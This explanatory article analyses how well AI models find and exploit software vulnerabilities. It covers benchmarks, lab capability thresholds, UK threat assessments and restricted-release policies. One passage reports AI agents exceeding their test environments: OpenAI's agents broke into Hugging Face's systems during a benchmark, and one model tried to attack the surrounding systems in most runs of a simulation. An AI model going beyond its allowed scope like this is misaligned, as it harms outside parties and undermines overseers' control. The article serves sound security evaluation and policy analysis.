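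The timing suggests that Mythos Preview caused the rise, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. Suppose a company had been spending $10,000 a month on an older model and finding 10 serious bugs. It might find 36 by switching to a better model on the same budget or by spending several times as much on the old one, and its CVE count would be the same in both cases.

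Numbering practices also distort CVE counts. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under only three CVE entries. Under its new practice, the same bugs would have added 316 entries, although Firefox would be no more or less secure.

Measuring the model's contribution would require running an old and a new model on the same versions of the same programs, with equal budgets. Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which bugs mattered. Those strengths could still lead to more patches, because maintainers would waste less time on bad reports.

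### How many bugs the models missed

The security company Echo held more of these conditions constant when it gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 the same code from three widely used projects, with the same scaffold and the same checks. The models produced 446 reports (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). After Echo removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and flaws an attacker couldn't reach, 121 distinct issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

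The maintainers' verdicts aren't public yet, and Echo hasn't named the projects because disclosure is still under way. The models had rated 45% of the issues as high or critical, but only 26% kept that rating after Echo validated them with its own tests. Echo rated one issue low after GLM-5.3 had rated it critical, Mythos 5.1 had rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol had classified it as documented behaviour.

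The overlap between models can also help estimate how many bugs none of them found. The ecologists' fish-counting method, called capture–recapture, has a simple formula for this. If one model finds n1 bugs, another finds n2, and m bugs appear in both sets, the total number N is roughly

N ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m.

Suppose model A finds 40 bugs in a program, model B finds 50, and 5 of these are the same. Model A found 5 of model B's 50 bugs, or 10%. If those 50 are typical of all the bugs in the program, model A found about 10% of the total, so the program would have about 400 bugs. Together the models found 85, which would leave about 315 undiscovered.

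Mitchell's article doesn't break down Echo's 121 issues by model, so the formula can't be applied to any one pair. But the three pairs can be combined. The 20 issues that two models found each count as one match, and the issue that all three found counts as three, because it matches in every pair. That makes 23 matches:

N ≈ (n1 × n2 + n1 × n3 + n2 × n3) ÷ 23.

The three models made 143 finds, counting an issue once for each model that found it. The estimated total number of issues is highest, at roughly 296, if each model found the same number, about 48. Mythos 5.1 found the most, so the estimate should be somewhat lower. If the true total were near 296, the three models together would have missed more than half of the issues.

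The small overlap could be due to chance, though Echo interprets it as a sign that the choice of model determines which bugs a team sees. If three equally good models each found a random 16% of 296 equally difficult bugs, about 101 bugs would be found once, 19 twice and 1 three times, which is almost exactly what Echo observed. Running one model three times would help show whether using different models made a difference. There is some better evidence that it did, since GPT-5.6 Sol found the most bugs on one project even though Mythos 5.1 found the most overall.

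The estimate of 296 would be too high if the models were good at finding different kinds of bugs. Suppose the program in the earlier example has only 144 bugs, half of them memory errors and half logic bugs. Model A finds 36 memory errors and 4 logic bugs, while model B finds 5 memory errors and 45 logic bugs. If each model finds a random selection of the bugs of each type, both will find about 5 of the same bugs. The formula again gives 400, nearly three times the true number.

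Models with the same weaknesses cause the opposite error, making the estimate too low. Suppose two models can find only the 50 easiest bugs in a program. If model A finds 40 of them and model B finds all 50, they share 40, and the formula gives a total of 50 even if the program has a thousand harder bugs.

The searches cost about $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 was the least reliable at judging what an attacker could exploit, but it found valid issues that Mythos 5.1 missed. Running it alongside Mythos 5.1 would have added less than a tenth to the cost.

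### How much people helped

Mozilla's staff steered their search more than Anthropic reports steering its own. By May, they were mostly telling the system which files and functions to search, based on their own judgement and automated signals. The basic instruction was that there was a bug in this part of the code, and that the model should find it and prove it with a test.

Nobody knew whether the chosen code contained a bug, so Mozilla gave the model much less help than a tester who hands it a function known to be faulty. Mozilla still narrowed the location, sometimes to a single function, and in its first experiments it also told the model to look for sandbox escapes. The 271 bugs are good evidence that Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in well-tested code, but they don't all count as strictly unguided discovery, because Mozilla helped choose which parts of Firefox to search.

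Greg Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, could give a model much less help. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes finding a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. He wanted software that many people used but that thousands of experts hadn't already searched. Google's Gemini helped him narrow the choice and suggested file-management plugins for WordPress, a system for building websites. Otto chose WPIDE, which runs on more than 40,000 sites.

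Following Gemini's instructions, he then installed the plugin and searched its code for a particular label without knowing what it meant. The flaw he eventually reported could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes to a site. An outside group validated it within a day, and it received a CVE number.

Otto chose the plugin and carried out the instructions, but the knowledge of where to look came from the model. The roles were closer to reversed at Mozilla, where staff chose the code and the models did most of the searching. A search can therefore need a lot of human labour but very little guidance, or the other way round, and calling it "autonomous" doesn't make clear which was missing. WPIDE was also a much easier target than Firefox. More than 90% of the vulnerabilities in WordPress sites are in plugins, so Otto's success is weak evidence of what AI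 can find in well-tested software.

An evaluation by Dragos, an industrial security company, left even more to the model. Its AI chief, Rob T. Lee, told Help Net Security that the company put a model on the network of a mock power plant and "told it almost nothing". The model distinguished the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers, then found two zero-days in software that manages data from protective relays, the devices that cut the power when they detect a fault. But Dragos had built the network and decided what was on it, so the model had far fewer places to look than it would in a real company's systems.

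For the worst curl flaw, it's harder to tell how much of the work was done by the person and how much by the tool. Tong reported it using OSS Scanner, and Stenberg, writing on daniel.haxx.se, only presumes that Anthropic's models were involved. Tong may have directed the search closely or just checked what the scanner produced. Stenberg writes that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months, so the label "found with AI" no longer distinguishes one report from another.

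People also did most of the work after the bugs were found. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others sorted the reports and tested the fixes. Some patches that came with the curl reports were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves.

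## What does the distinction change in judging the threat?

A model that is good only at guided analysis can help attack computers that lack a security update, because the update shows where the flaw is. A zero-day attack requires someone to find the flaw first, which takes unguided discovery. Neither ability does much harm without a working exploit. A model that finds hundreds of flaws may therefore be less dangerous than one that finds none but can reliably exploit published flaws.

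### How often attackers need an unknown flaw

Most attackers don't have to discover new vulnerabilities. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, citing the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2025, while CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws added about 400. Only about 40 of those 400 were zero-days when attackers first used them, so roughly nine in ten were already public.

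The real share of zero-days may be higher, because victims don't always notice an attack that uses one. Google's analysts counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, and using that figure instead of the 40 would raise the share from 10% to 20%. But both figures are counts of flaws, not attacks. Criminals can use one n-day against thousands of organisations, while a spy with a zero-day has good reason to use it sparingly.

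Many attacks don't involve a software flaw at all. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began when an attacker exploited a public-facing application or remote-access service, tricked somebody with a phishing message, or misused a valid account. Exploiting an application or service can involve a zero-day, but phishing and account misuse need only a careless employee or a stolen password.

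### Exploit tests, by what the model was given

Anthropic published the results of three exploit-building tests in May 2026. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe how much each test gave away:

| Test | What the model got | Mythos Preview's full exploits |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch | 21 of 41 |
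| ExploitGym | Source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | 157 of 898 |
| SCONE-bench | The code of a smart contract | 12 of 12 |

In ExploitBench, every model could at least reach or trigger the flaws when given the patch. Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards an exploit, and no other model took full control of V8 in Anthropic's runs. One other model on the public scoreboard did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, using a proprietary scaffold. A test that stopped at triggering the flaw would have missed most of the difference between these models.

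ExploitGym gives models even more help, since they start with an input that already triggers the flaw. Opus 4.6 still built only 15 exploits in the two hours allowed, about a tenth as many as Mythos Preview. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60% to 70% of the flaws can give an attacker full control, which would mean Mythos Preview exploited 25% to 29% of the flaws that can.

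SCONE-bench is the only one of the three that makes the model find the flaw. It tests models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, with up to eight attempts at each, and took a simulated $35 million. But smart contracts are tiny compared with a browser, and the test included only contracts that somebody had exploited in real life, so every contract had a flaw worth finding.

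Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit building, so this result doesn't establish a lead in discovery.

OpenAI has since run an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and needed fewer tokens, especially on shorter solutions. The models again had a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it.

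Telling a model about one flaw doesn't stop it from looking for others. In 69 tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark, Mythos Preview reached the goal without using the flaw it had been given. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later simulation built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A model's score on a guided test can therefore understate what the model will look for by itself.

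### What the laboratories' thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It reaches the higher one, Critical, if it can discover zero-days and build working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. (Hardened systems have extra protections that make flaws difficult to exploit.) A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

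Each threshold offers two routes, and they differ in how much discovery they require:

| Threshold | Route | Does it require unguided discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | No. N-days or stolen passwords could be enough |
| High | Automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Partly. Discovery has to be automated, but the flaws needn't be unknown |
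| Critical | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems | Yes, without human help |
| Critical | Novel attacks from a general goal | Not necessarily. The novelty could be in how the model combines known methods |

A model that can't search a codebase could thus reach High, and conceivably Critical. Both levels require safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August, so these definitions may change.

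Cheng and colleagues write in Anthropic's own account that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn them into complete attacks. This ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations.

The cyber tests that Google DeepMind reports under its Frontier Safety Framework include CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to carry out an attack with several stages. Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. The test is closer to OpenAI's second route to Critical than to searching source code, so a low score doesn't show that a model can't find zero-days.

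### The evidence for placing GPT-6 Astra at Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level. Astra was the first model the company had placed there. The evidence came from both guided and unguided tests.

Astra's most striking result, a perfect score on ExploitBench, came from a guided test in which the model got the source code, a description of each flaw, and the patch. OpenAI also suspects that recall of training data inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process.

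Another test, Sandbox Bench, comes closer to unguided discovery. It has 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, and the model gets the source code. Astra broke into 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into 1. All but one of the flaws were zero-days.

The best evidence is from tests on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra got the source code, standard research tools, web access, up to 64 assistant agents and an instruction to compromise the target. OpenAI's security experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the kernel and used one to gain full control from an ordinary account. The browser took 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the version Astra had attacked lacked some of the usual protections and asked it to adapt its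 exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

These two tests measured unguided discovery and also required a working exploit. The experts' correction was a human step, but it didn't show the model where to find a flaw.

An outside company, Irregular, tested Astra on real software and devices with no planted flaws and no set route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, but 86 isn't a count of them, because some challenges could be solved with known vulnerabilities. One zero-day let an attacker run commands on servers using a popular database. Another, which Astra found by reverse-engineering a phone's compiled software, let an app alter text messages that it only had permission to read.

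Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its evaluation. Astra's browser exploit worked with the sandbox switched off, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Astra did defeat hardened software in OpenAI's own tests, perhaps because OpenAI gave it more time or more agents.

The public evidence that Astra can find zero-days by itself is therefore strong. There is less evidence that it can do so against "many" systems, as OpenAI's definition requires, because the company describes success against only two fully hardened targets. OpenAI may still have been right to apply the label, because waiting for proof on many more systems would have meant developing the model for longer without the stricter safeguards.

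### Overrating and underrating cheap models

Treating success on an isolated function as discovery overstates the threat. When AISLE tested small models on the FreeBSD flaw, a person had already found the function that contained it. Anyone who took those results as proof that cheap models can find zero-days in operating systems would greatly overestimate how many attackers can find them, and might also conclude that restricting access to the best models is pointless.

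A model that fails to find vulnerabilities on its own can still be dangerous, because it can get the location from a published fix or from a scaffold that picks out suspicious code before the model sees it. Even a model that found almost nothing in a whole-codebase benchmark could help someone attack computers that haven't been updated.

Attackers already seem to be benefiting from models in this way. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen this rise since September 2026. The agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It adds that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attacks became faster and more persistent, but they didn't require a model that could find a zero-day.

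In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC also separated the two threats. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already fallen to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further. It linked better zero-day discovery to skilled groups that could fine-tune models or build their own.

The NCSC's November 2026 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the outlook to 2028. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* summarises the review published alongside it. Most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak passwords and deception, but attackers increasingly use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster. The NCSC expects criminals to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming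 for UK firms* that the danger comes from old vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long, not from new methods of attack.

In June, Horne predicted that attackers would use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in outdated technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. That forecast doesn't depend on progress in unguided discovery. Some outdated technology is hard to update, so a known vulnerability in it can stay useful to attackers for years.

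### Attackers and defenders

An attacker can succeed with one usable flaw, so defenders have to deal with all of them. Suppose a program has 50 exploitable flaws and its developers find and fix 40. If an attacker's search has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining 10, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one, so fixing four fifths of the flaws would have protected users very little.

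However, the remaining flaws are probably harder to find, especially if the defenders had the better model. If the attacker's weaker model has only a 1% chance of finding each of the same 10 flaws, its chance of finding at least one falls to about 10%. Searching first with a better model can therefore protect users well even when it leaves many bugs behind, but the protection fades as attackers get better models.

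One flaw isn't always enough for an attacker. An attack on a browser usually needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox, and fixing either one breaks the attack. But Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had access to Mythos Preview, saw it combine low-severity bugs into serious attacks. Defenders who postpone every minor fix may leave in place the bugs that such an attack needs.

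OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes two structural advantages for defenders. They can let AI agents read their code, and they can use the best models before open-weight models gain similar abilities. The first advantage is smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too. It is larger for a company's private systems, where an outsider may have to work from compiled programs or probe a running service.

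Defenders also have to fix what they find. OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people to search over 100 areas of its own services. Agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates, and tests on running software reproduced 19.5%. Some of the others may have been real, because missing software or wrong settings sometimes stopped a test from working. After this testing, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. The team still had to find out who was responsible for each system, and later found that some completed fixes hadn't reached all the machines that needed them.

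Publishing a fix also turns a zero-day into an n-day. Attackers who couldn't have found OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws themselves may be able to use them once the patches are public. Large defensive searches make users safer if updates arrive quickly, but could increase the risk to owners of machines that aren't updated, at least from attackers who depend on guided analysis.

### The case for restricted release

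Anthropic argues that releasing its strongest models to defenders first gives them time to fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. In August 2026, it began widening access, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code, but they receive only findings and suggested patches, and can't use the scanner to ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. It also offers $35 million in credits for open-source security work.

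This arrangement withholds the exploit but reveals the location, so a dishonest customer could take a suggested patch to another model for guided analysis. Limiting outputs should therefore work best when the provider can check that customers own the code they scan, which is difficult for open-source software that anybody can copy. Its effectiveness also depends on how good the other model is at building exploits.

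OpenAI chose a similar approach for Astra. It first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to offer defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company acknowledges that its safeguards can interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt long-running tasks unrelated to security.

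Restricted access also gives a few companies considerable influence over other people's defences. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that many UK organisations using AI to find vulnerabilities will, in the short term, mostly use tools from frontier AI companies. If those companies choose the wrong customers, they could refuse an organisation a search that its attackers can already perform.

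Some sceptics doubt that the danger justified these restrictions. According to Epoch AI, they argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet its release caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests too easy to separate the models. It expects wide access to abilities like Mythos Preview's to increase successful attacks unless developers and users patch much faster.

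How long restrictions can help depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. Open-weight models may catch up faster in some abilities than in others. If the open-weight GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 at building exploits, as CAISI's overall comparison suggests, it could trigger many known flaws but would turn few of them into full exploits. A single estimate of how many months open-weight models lag could therefore be too long for n-day analysis and too short for building exploits.

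Restrictions on the best models do little to stop the attacks the NCSC has been seeing, which use known weaknesses and models that attackers already have. They can delay the spread of the ability to find zero-days and build difficult exploits. The NCSC evidently thinks organisations shouldn't rely on that delay. In December it warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

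### What an evaluation should report

Readers can't tell which threat a result bears on unless the evaluators describe the task in enough detail. OpenAI's browser and kernel tests are a useful example, because the company reports more about them than is usual:

| What to report | Why it matters | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Code supplied | A function, a file and a whole program pose different problems | The target's source code and working builds |
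| Hints | A patch, description or type of flaw can do part of the search | A goal, but no expert ideas |
| Attempts | Many tries can hide a low success rate | Up to 64 assistant agents, but no number of runs |
| Cost | The total, including failed runs, shows who could afford the search | Hours for each success, but no price |
| False positives | Somebody has to check every report | No figure |
| Human steps | People may have chosen the target, steered the search or checked the result | Supervision, validation and the request to adapt the browser exploit |

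Evaluators should also say whether any real flaw counted as success or only a particular one, and whether success meant a written report, a crash or a working exploit. If the flaws were already public, the date the model's training data ended helps readers judge how much the model could have learned about them in training.

The most important figure missing from the Astra tests is the number of attempts. OpenAI refers to "several" evaluations on targets "including" a browser and a kernel, but gives results for only those two. If they were the only targets, two successes would suggest that Astra can break into most hardened software given a day or two. Two successes on twenty targets would still be alarming, but an attacker would have to expect, and pay for, about nine failures for every success.
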